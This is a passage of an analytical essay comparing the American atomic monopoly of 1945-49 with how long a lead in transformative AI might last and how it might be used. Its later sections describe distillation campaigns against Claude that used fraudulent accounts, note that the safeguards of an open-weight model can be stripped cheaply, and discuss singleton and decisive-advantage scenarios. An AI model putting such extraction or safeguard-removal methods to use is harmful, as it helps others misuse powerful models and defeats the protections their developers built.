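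The consultants also left open when the United States would give up its bombs. It would hand over knowledge and plants in stages, starting with raw materials, and could go on making bombs until it chose to stop. They thought the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect how well it worked, so they left the order to the diplomats. They assured American readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be in a favourable position because its plants would still be on American soil. The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read this assurance too.

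### What Baruch added and Gromyko proposed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on changes. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement, as *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, points out. Baruch's speech to the United Nations commission, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of offences such as owning a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no country could use its Security Council veto to avoid punishment. Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

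The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the condition more strictly, saying that the United States would give up its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

Five days later Gromyko proposed to ban atomic weapons first. Under his draft treaty, countries would promise not to make or use them and would destroy any they had within three months.

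| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns them | The Authority controls the supply, but private firms may do the mining | Governments keep them |
| Plants making fissile material | The Authority runs them | The Authority runs them | Governments keep them |
| Checks | Mainly a search for hidden mines and plants | The same, with an early survey of the world's uranium | A committee would work out methods later |
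| Punishment | Not mentioned | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | Washington decides when to stop making them | Disposed of once control is working | Destroyed within three months |

Baruch made the veto his main issue, which was a poor choice. Acheson, the journalist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it or not, whatever the Security Council's voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public so often that his position on the veto was essential that he could no longer trade it for something more useful.

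### Who would have to go first

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. American officials thought their bombs made up for the Soviet army's strength in Europe. If they destroyed the bombs first, they would have only Stalin's word that he was not building his own, because they had no means of checking inside the Soviet Union. Gromyko did little to reassure them. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*, when others asked him that summer to explain his plan, he replied that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that cooperation among nations was the only guarantee of control.

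The Soviet government objected that it would have to open its territory to surveyors while American factories went on making bombs. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, made this the centre of its first detailed attack on the plan. Wallace agreed with much of the objection. He wrote to Truman in July that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. Soviet officials also did not expect the Authority to be neutral. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, wrote that it would "in reality" probably be American, since the United States and its friends had most of the votes at the United Nations.

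The United States could have reversed its first step more easily than the Soviet Union could have reversed its own. If the United States had destroyed its bombs and the treaty had then collapsed, it could have built more, because Gromyko's plan left it with Hanford, Oak Ridge and its experienced engineers. In June 1946 it had only nine bombs. Once foreign surveyors had mapped Soviet mines and laboratories, the Soviet Union could not have made their locations secret again. On this point the Soviet complaint was stronger than most Americans realised, partly because hardly anyone in Washington knew how few bombs there were. One war plan of January 1946 assumed 196, when there were about seven. But American officials were right that an unverified ban would have restrained only the side that kept to it.

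The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, from the Wilson Center, traces the change through Stalin's cables. On 12 October Skobeltsyn warned Molotov and Beria that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification at all. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin to let him propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. The wording had changed, but the Soviet Union would have kept its veto in the Council. Holloway warns that Stalin and Molotov may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and needed a reasonable-sounding alternative to do so.

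On 31 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe wrongly place this vote in the Security Council.) The abstentions stopped the plan because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Council. The arguments hardly changed after that. In November 1948 Soviet diplomats had instructions to treat a proposed system of production quotas as useless without a ban on the weapons, according to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The United Nations record shows that after more than three years of talks, a speaker in the General Assembly was still objecting that the ban proposed by the Soviet Union had no effective means of enforcement.

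### The Atomic Energy Act and the British bomb

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, while the commission was debating how to share atomic knowledge. The Act made it a crime to share most of that knowledge. It classed nearly all information about making bombs, fissile material or atomic power as "restricted data", and a person who passed such data to another country in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

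This put the law at odds with the negotiations. Barnard and colleagues had warned that the United Nations commission could not begin its work unless the United States gave its members enough information to judge the plan. Much of that information was already public, and a panel of wartime laboratory heads had recommended eventually releasing the rest even without international control. Acheson's committee thought these first disclosures could shorten a determined five-year bomb programme by a year at most.

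The Act made no exception for Britain, although the two governments had built the bomb together. Few members of Congress knew what Roosevelt had promised Britain. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, officials had hidden a wartime agreement with Churchill on atomic cooperation even from Truman, who ignored it when he found out. The British had also agreed in July 1945 that the United States should receive all the jointly bought uranium ore while the war lasted. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records their warning that this would leave Britain with no reserve.

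In January 1947 Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, and a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. The United States had not yet promised to defend Western Europe, and the ministers did not want to depend entirely on a country that had just ended its atomic partnership with Britain. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. On 3 October 1952 his team exploded a plutonium bomb inside a ship off the north-west coast of Australia.

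Britain had a bomb six years after the Act, although it was in many ways an easy country to hold back. It was short of money, friendly to Washington and in less of a hurry than Stalin. Secrecy may have delayed the British by making them repeat work, but it did not dissuade them and probably gave them another reason to go ahead. The Act came too late to be effective against the Soviet Union, because Fuchs had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

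American secrecy was also inconsistent. Groves, who guarded secrets more closely than anyone, supported publishing Smyth's official history of the project in August 1945. He wanted to justify the money he had spent and set a clear limit on what people could discuss, and he thought the book would be of little use to the Soviets. The first edition mentioned that the Hanford reactors had unexpectedly "poisoned" themselves (their own waste products absorbed neutrons and stopped the reaction). Groves had the passage removed from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

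Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that the country could keep or give away. Scientists tried hard to explain that the basic physics was public and that the hard part was industrial, but Zaidi and Dafoe find that this had little effect on public opinion. This mistaken belief made secrecy look like a real alternative to a treaty.

### Buying up the uranium

Groves also tried to keep uranium and thorium from other countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy both materials around the world. Its most important source was the Belgian Congo, which had the richest ore. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the Manhattan Project hid the spending from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

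Groves (1945), in the secret letter *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, told Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, on 3 December 1945 that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the output of countries already producing uranium. His figures for ore still in the ground were much less favorable. This letter is the source of the 97% figure in Gordin, who writes more broadly that the Trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium.

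| Kind of supply | Share held by the Trust's group of nations | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | Not stated |
| Large deposits of lower grade, suitable for early commercial use | 60%, in South Africa | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits, usable in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35%, in the United States and India | The Soviet Union and Argentina |

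Groves told Patterson that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. He thought that the Soviet Union could not use its own poor ores "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", and Stalin decided to disregard them. Groves also assumed that an atomic project needed at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, but Soviet physicists had already found that much in Germany. His letter mentions neither Germany nor Czechoslovakia, which became the main Soviet sources. The Trust could not buy ore in territory that the Soviet army controlled.

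From April 1946, Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. The United States extended its controls to most trade with the Soviet bloc in 1948, but the Western allies did not set up a committee to coordinate their controls until after the first Soviet test, Joe-1. These restrictions, similar to today's controls on AI chips, did not stop the Soviet Union from using factories in its own zone of Germany, such as the calcium works at Bitterfeld. If they delayed anything, it was probably the Soviet gaseous diffusion plant, which the first Soviet bomb did not need.

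The shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet project, and Gordin thinks it did so significantly. But the Trust caused only part of the shortage, since Soviet geologists had hardly looked for uranium before 1943. Without the Trust, Moscow might have tried to buy ore from the Congo, but Belgium might well have refused to sell. It seems fair to guess that the Trust's purchases delayed the project by some months, perhaps a year, which was useful for the money spent but did not amount to a ban.

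### What a ban would have required

To stop the Soviet project, someone would have had to find it and then make Stalin give it up. Finding it would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors repeatedly to the closed cities in the Urals, the mines and the laboratories. Stalin opposed any such inspections. Besides the bomb project, inspectors would have seen the labour camps that supplied many of its builders and miners, and how weak the war had left the country.

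Inspections would also have shown the American Air Force what to target. A survey of the kind Baruch proposed would have provided much of the information on Soviet atomic plants that the Harmon committee still lacked in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

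The plan's penalties were no more credible than its inspections. Baruch promised swift punishment, but the only serious punishment for a great power was war, and the United States was in no position to fight one in 1946. Neither the Authority nor the Security Council would have had forces of its own able to defeat the Soviet Union. Removing the veto would have made it easier for a majority to vote for punishment, but the United States would still have had to carry it out.

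A credible threat might have persuaded Stalin to admit inspectors. But Washington had no way to make its threat credible without inspectors already in the Soviet Union, who could have found the targets.

### Whether a better offer could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined": it had several causes, and removing one would not have prevented it. Besides the trade-off over inspection and the quarrel over stages, they point to weak support on both sides. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as long as war with the Soviet Union was possible, and few worried about an arms race because they expected to stay ahead. Baruch's team supported control only on terms that required little sacrifice from the United States. By mid-1946, about the time Baruch spoke, the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet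 side was doing the same, and also trying to learn about the American programme.

The policymaking was also muddled. Officials competed for control of atomic diplomacy, and the scientists who favoured a treaty spent much of their energy on the fight over civilian control at home. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better process would have changed the result. They think success would have required much larger changes, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept a subordinate place in the world, fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, or rough equality in atomic and conventional forces.

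The case that no agreement was ever possible rests mainly on Stalin. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, four months before Byrnes brought a first American plan to Moscow, and he did not slow it down during the talks. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. He explained that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American one. If that explanation is right, Stalin's refusal depended at least partly on the American position, and the United States never made an offer that tested how much.

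People who think a better offer might have worked can point to Wallace's criticisms and to the Soviet move on inspection in November 1946. Under a fairer plan, the United States would have stopped making bombs when the treaty was signed and matched each Soviet disclosure with one of its own. It would have given up little by doing so in 1946, when its factories were making very few bombs. The offer would also have shown whether Stalin objected to the order of the steps or to inspection itself.

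Later events suggest that the main obstacle was inspection. In January 1952, when the Soviet Union had its own bombs, its delegation proposed that a ban and strict international control take effect at the same time. That removed much of the dispute over which should come first, but the Soviets still insisted that inspectors must not interfere in a country's internal affairs, and there was still no agreement. The comparison is imperfect, because by then there was a war in Korea and far less trust than in 1946, but better timing alone probably would not have saved Baruch's plan. An offer before Hiroshima, as Bohr wanted, might have had a better chance, since Stalin had not yet committed his economy to the bomb, but he would still have had to let foreign inspectors in.

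### The contrast with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 2025, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared that treaty with Baruch's earlier plan. In Hatz's summary, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because Soviet leaders regarded it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the weapons from anyone else.

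By then, American officials feared that many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara expected that eight more might have them by 1973, and Washington and Moscow formed a tacit partnership to prevent this. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

Mutual vulnerability probably helped, but the treaty also required much less of the superpowers than a ban would have in 1946. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, and it required inspection only in countries that had none. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb in 1946 and would have had to give up building one, could keep its weapons in 1968 while helping to prevent other countries from getting them.

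## Would a lead in transformative AI be as short?

The American atomic lead lasted four years because the bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, publications and spies showed Soviet scientists how to build it, and Stalin made the whole economy supply the uranium and the factories. American analysts misjudged how fast the Soviets were progressing. A lead in transformative AI would last about as long only if similar causes ended it at a similar speed, and some of them act much faster on software.

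### What the comparison is good for

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually object that the two technologies are too different. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies develop most of it, it changes quickly, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz, in the review of 43 works, accepts these differences but still finds useful concepts and warnings in the comparison. Researchers can also use it to get people to consider radical proposals, such as an international monopoly on computing power. They learn something even when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Hatz adds that AI is developing so fast that the most relevant nuclear comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

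*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American policy. Its examples include an official commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and an energy secretary who in 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons finds the analogy helpful on one point, the danger of letting one person make an enormous decision, such as a president launching nuclear weapons or a company head releasing an AI model. But a released model does its harm later, when people misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. This difference affects how long a lead lasts, because the American government never had to sell access to its bombs to pay for Hanford, whereas AI companies earn money by letting the public, including their rivals, use their models.

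In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze complains that people who are uncertain turn to history and usually find a comforting story, such as one in which governments managed the nuclear arms race. People can take the same comfort from the four-year atomic monopoly if they conclude from it that no lead will last long enough to be dangerous.

### Proof that it can be done, and published knowledge

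Ord (2022), in a study of the wartime atomic programmes, counts the feasibility of a bomb among the most important secrets. He compares starting a bomb project to bidding in an auction where bidders pay even if they bid too little to win the prize. A government that knows the weapon is feasible no longer risks spending money on something that can't be built. The Soviet Union expanded its project in 1942, after learning that other countries were working on a bomb, and again after Hiroshima.

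Whenever AI companies release a stronger model, they prove to their rivals that it can be built. The first atomic bomb was a sudden jump, but the strategic value of AI is continuous, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues. Rivals therefore get many small proofs instead of one large one. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's assessment that by September the Chinese company Zhipu had a model that could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview.

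Published knowledge also spreads faster in AI than it did in nuclear physics. In 1940 American physicists announced the discovery of neptunium, the element between uranium and plutonium, in a paper that pointed towards the plutonium bomb. Ord reports that Soviet scientists made use of it only three years later, after spies had drawn their attention to plutonium. Such an oversight is hard to imagine in AI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017, and developers everywhere adopted it. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society, that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that Chinese companies usually describe their new methods in detail when they release a model. Open information mainly helped the follower in the 1940s, but in AI it also helps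 the leader, because American companies keep their best models closed and so can learn from Chinese work more easily than Chinese companies can learn from theirs.

### Why a stolen model works at once

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. A company sets these numbers through training, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training, as soon as they have suitable chips.

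The bomb design that Fuchs passed on came from a much smaller part of the work. By Ord's breakdown, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford took 80% of the American programme's money, while Los Alamos and other research took 8%. He warns that money understates the difficulty of the science, because good scientists were so scarce. Khariton had the design in 1945 but had to wait until 1949 for the plutonium. Every further bomb needed its own plutonium, whereas a thief can copy model weights as often as he likes.

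Stolen weights are also of limited use. The thief needs chips to run the model, and a great many to run it for millions of users. The weights also don't include the knowledge of how to train the next model. A single theft would end the victim's lead in the stolen model, but the victim could regain the lead with its next one.

The best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 concern distillation, which does not require access to the weights. The copier sends a model a huge number of questions, records its answers and any reasoning it displays, and trains another model to imitate them. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.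 Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study from an American think tank, puts the total for the four companies at 44.8 million exchanges or more. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gives a much higher figure for Alibaba alone, 151 million queries. Anthropic's earlier count of 28.8 million covered six weeks, and the higher figure may cover a longer period.

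The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory that September. They accused six companies of distillation and judged that it was the core of the companies' development strategy. They say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to train its own Kimi K3. This fits Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which the only misuse case involving the company's strongest model families is one of distillation.

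The agencies' account is unreliable in some details. They date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they say it copied include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. "Core" also seems too strong for DeepSeek's use of Claude, since Anthropic attributes only about 150,000 exchanges to the company. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, because about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances, but warns that benchmark scores cannot separate those from the gains due to distillation. It is similarly hard to separate the Soviet Union's own progress on the bomb from what it gained through Fuchs's spying.

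Distillation works only if the copier can query the model. A leader could prevent it by keeping the model private, but would lose the revenue from selling access. Companies are first trying defences that sacrifice less revenue. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. The security agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect a copier. By mid-October 2026, Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its export blacklist, for distillation.

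Many Chinese companies also give their weights away, whereas the Soviet Union did not give away atomic bombs after its first test, Joe-1. Zhipu's model is open-weight, so anyone can download it, and the House committee says that a user can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Criminals and small states could therefore get a model comparable to Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, without stealing anything, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

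### How fast secrets leaked from the Manhattan Project

Ord uses the wartime spying to estimate how quickly ideas would leak from an AI laboratory. Soviet intelligence had a summary of the MAUD report two months after the British committee finished it, but took about two years to learn of British scientists' theory that plutonium could fuel a bomb. He infers that even an AI developer with security as tight as that at Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be only just behind, so he thinks research on controlling AI has to proceed alongside the development of more powerful systems. He concedes that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, perhaps because so many educated people sympathised with communism, but guesses that spying will remain effective.

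The estimate of how fast ideas leak is reasonable, but a leaked idea does not immediately let a rival catch up. Soviet scientists learned most of the important ideas within two years but did not test a bomb until 1949, because they first had to produce the plutonium. An AI developer that learned a secret training method would still need chips, data and time to use it. If it stole the trained model's weights instead, it would avoid most of that delay.

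Aschenbrenner worried more about the ideas. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another part of *Situational Awareness*, he argued in 2024 that new algorithms would soon matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger, and that a spy could pick them up at any San Francisco party. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese models were close behind when that period ended in the summer of 2026, but open research, distillation and China's own work could explain this as well as leaks could. Graylin mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos Preview. He also mentions a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Using a model without permission gives someone much less than having its weights, but both lapses happened at a company with strong reasons to prevent them.

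### Chips compared with uranium

Governments that want to slow a rival have concentrated on advanced chips, which are much harder to copy than software. Developers need them in large numbers, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply, as the Combined Development Trust tried to control uranium. Sastry and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviewed, borrow this logic but point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They add that the release of trained model weights has no nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips.

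| | Uranium, 1945–49 | Advanced AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of supply | The Trust's group of nations had 97% of current output but only 35% of the large low-grade deposits | Huawei, a leading Chinese maker, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia |
| The rival's own sources | Ore in Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia | Chinese chips, one to two generations behind |
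| Ways round the controls | Seizing German stocks | Smuggling, and renting chips in other countries |
| Use | Each bomb needs its own fissile material | The same chips can train and run many models, but they become outdated |

Chips should be harder to replace than ore. To get uranium, Stalin needed prospectors, miners and a willingness to ignore the cost. Chinese chipmakers cannot obtain the machines they need to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and they cannot yet make a necessary kind of fast memory in quantity. Anthropic points out that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the American export controls, and that its manufacturers are still far behind. If supply were the only factor, one would expect a lead in AI to last longer than the atomic one.

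By late 2026 the export controls had kept China short of chips without keeping its models far behind. The estimate for Huawei in the table comes from Anthropic's May 2026 paper, which forecasts that the share will fall to 2% in 2027. Chinese executives say a shortage of computing power is a main constraint. But American prosecutors had charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Anthropic was still asking for tighter controls in July, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

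The gap between American and Chinese models shrank while Washington was tightening the controls. Graylin concludes that the controls are failing, but that does not follow, since the gap might have closed completely without them. Anthropic, by contrast, predicts that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition, and nobody has tested its prediction, because the loopholes have remained open.

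### How hard the rival is trying

China's government supports AI but has not mobilised the country for it as Stalin did for the bomb. The House committee describes state investment funds, subsidised computing and a State Council order to build an open-source AI industry with international influence. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) credits Beijing with learning from the Manhattan Project to invest in talent and fund research steadily. Graylin sees much less direction from the government. He says Chinese companies release their weights because they are competing with one another for customers and researchers. After Washington allowed the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing required companies to get approval before buying them, and apparently none had been sold by the time he wrote. A government racing at any cost would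 probably not have delayed those purchases. But Beijing could still decide to do more, and treating its present effort as its maximum would repeat Groves's mistake about Stalin.

The United States is also trying harder to stay ahead than it did after the war, when its bomb programme slowed down while the Soviet one grew. According to Graylin, American technology companies have committed to investing more than $800 billion a year in AI from 2025 to 2027. Ord puts the cost of the whole wartime bomb programme at about $30 billion in 2016 dollars.

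An AI company's nearest rival may be in its own country. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that tens of firms and countries are developing AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit. Graylin reports that GPT-5.5, from the American company OpenAI, did as well as Mythos Preview on new cybersecurity tests and was open to all users. A company can therefore lose its lead within weeks while its country keeps one. Government control might change this. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that company rules and state control move closer together once a company treats its own models as dangerous capabilities. A government that merged its country's AI laboratories and classified their work would remove domestic rivals and probably slow leaks.

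### What outsiders can observe

Governments have misjudged their rivals' progress in AI too. Graylin writes that neither Washington nor Beijing knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 compressed a year's worth of policy debate into a single news cycle. But anyone can test an AI model the day it is released, whereas the CIA's analysts spent years trying to infer Soviet progress from shipments of calcium.

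An unreleased model is much harder to observe than an atomic test. Joe-1 left radioactive debris that an aircraft could collect over the Pacific, but training a model leaves no such trace. Outsiders can see a large data centre, estimate its electricity use and guess how much computing it does, but they cannot tell from this how capable the model is. People outside Anthropic and its partners knew what Mythos Preview could do mainly because Anthropic told them. If the company had kept quiet, public rankings would have understated its lead.

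Chinese developers also now seem to keep their best models to themselves, according to Anthropic, and the House committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced ones. If both sides withhold their strongest models, the leader may not know when its lead has ended, and the follower may not know how far behind it is. But secrecy can itself be a clue. Ord recounts that in 1940 Soviet scientists worked out that the Americans must be building a bomb when the names of prominent physicists began to disappear from journals. A company that stopped releasing models but kept buying chips might give itself away the same way.

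### Would a lead fade or widen?

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models are rough. In 2026 Graylin put it at two to three months, and in May of that year Anthropic put it at several months or more. In November the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that the United States could no longer count on a six-month lead in cybersecurity.

Graylin cites the four-year atomic monopoly to argue against the view that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will gain a lasting, perhaps permanent, advantage. He thinks that AI has no finish line, that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds, and that China has already closed most of a gap that was once 12 to 14 months. The hydrogen bomb supports his argument better than the first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested a device that used some fusion in 1953, one year after the United States, and a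 true hydrogen bomb in 1955, with much less help from spies. But the American lead in the number of bombs kept growing for years after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, so a rival that gains a capability has not necessarily caught up.

The gap in AI has also shrunk unevenly. SCSP took six readings from an index that combines results on more than 50 benchmarks, produced by the research group Epoch AI. The best American model was about 26 points ahead of the best Chinese one in September 2023, 3 points ahead in January 2025 and 9 points ahead that November. A later comparison put the American model Claude Fable 5 at 163 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 158. The American score had risen by about 21 points in the previous year and a half, so the 5-point gap represented roughly four months of progress.

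People who expect the lead to widen think that AI will soon do much of the work of improving AI. An AI model can write code, run experiments and help train its successor, whereas an atomic bomb could not help anyone build the next one. Anthropic argues that a developer with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and so build better models, which then speed up further research. An advantage in computing would thus compound into a durable lead in AI.

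An example with invented numbers shows what this argument requires. Suppose two developers each advance one unit a month, the leader is three months ahead, and AI doubles each developer's pace once that developer reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and advances six units in the next three months. The follower then reaches it, doubles its own pace, and covers the same six units in another three months. The lead is still three months, but the distance between the two has doubled from three units to six, which could greatly affect what the leader can do.

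The lead grows only if the follower gets less help from AI than the leader did. Suppose a shortage of chips limits the follower to one and a half units a month. It then needs four months to cover the six units, so the lead has grown from three months to four and will keep growing. Copying shortens the lead, because a follower that can distil the leader's new models or steal their weights gets much of the leader's progress without repeating the research.

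Up to late 2026, copying, shared knowledge and China's own engineering had largely made up for its chip shortage. On that evidence, a lead in publicly available models would last months, far less than the atomic monopoly's four years. A developer that kept its best model private, protected the weights and used the model to speed up its own research might stay ahead for longer. How much longer is very uncertain, because estimates of the gap come from released models and AI was only beginning to do a large share of the research.

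## Would a lead in transformative AI be as little used?

The United States made little use of its atomic monopoly because it had few bombs and could not find the Soviet plants, it would probably have lost Western Europe in a war, and Truman did not want to start one. A government that led in AI might gain far greater capabilities within months. It would also face rivals with nuclear weapons, which Stalin did not have until 1949.

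### The case that months would be enough

Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage", thought the chance of one project gaining it depended on how fast AI improves after reaching roughly human ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he reasoned that if the change took only days or weeks, one project would probably complete it alone, because competitors are usually at least a few months apart. If it took decades, several projects would go through it side by side. A project that had a strong superintelligence to itself for some months could stop the others and set up a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single authority with no rival in the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes the atomic monopoly as such an opportunity, but the American stockpile was too small to stop rivals before 1949, and perhaps even in 1949.

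In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in AI could be worth as much as the coalition's lead in military technology in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, and defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a much shorter lead could matter as much with AI because he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If AI improves itself very quickly, he thinks a few months might be enough. The Gulf War is good evidence of what a technological lead is worth once an army has the equipment. It provides little evidence of how quickly a leader could equip its army, because the coalition fought with weapons that its members had spent years building and testing.

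*Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes to him the claim that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

In a 2018 post called "The abruptness of nuclear weapons", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared weapons by the cost of a given explosive power and found that the first atomic bombs were not much cheaper than ordinary explosives. He still guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was a decisive strategic advantage, though a two-year lead would not have been. He thought a lead in any other technology would have to be much longer to be decisive.

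One reader replied that four years had not been enough, because the United States had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948 and only slow aircraft to carry them. The official figures support this for most of the monopoly, though less clearly for its last months. The same reader thought the bomb a poor analogy for AI, since bombs took years to mass-produce and anyone can copy finished software at once. If so, the leader in AI could use its lead sooner than the United States could use its atomic one. Another reader doubted that nuclear weapons were special, since a four-year lead in fighter aircraft, tanks or code-breaking would also have decided the Second World War.

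### How much growth fits into a lead

The value of a lead depends partly on how much the leader can grow during it. If some capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows during the lead by a factor of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

Suppose a country has a six-month lead and the amount of research its AI systems can do doubles every six weeks. Its research capacity would double about four times, growing roughly sixteenfold, before the rival reached the point where the leader began. By comparison, the American bomb stockpile took three years, from June 1946 to June 1949, to grow nineteenfold.

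| Doubling time | Growth in a 3-month lead | In a 6-month lead | In a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4 times | 16 times | About 65,500 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |

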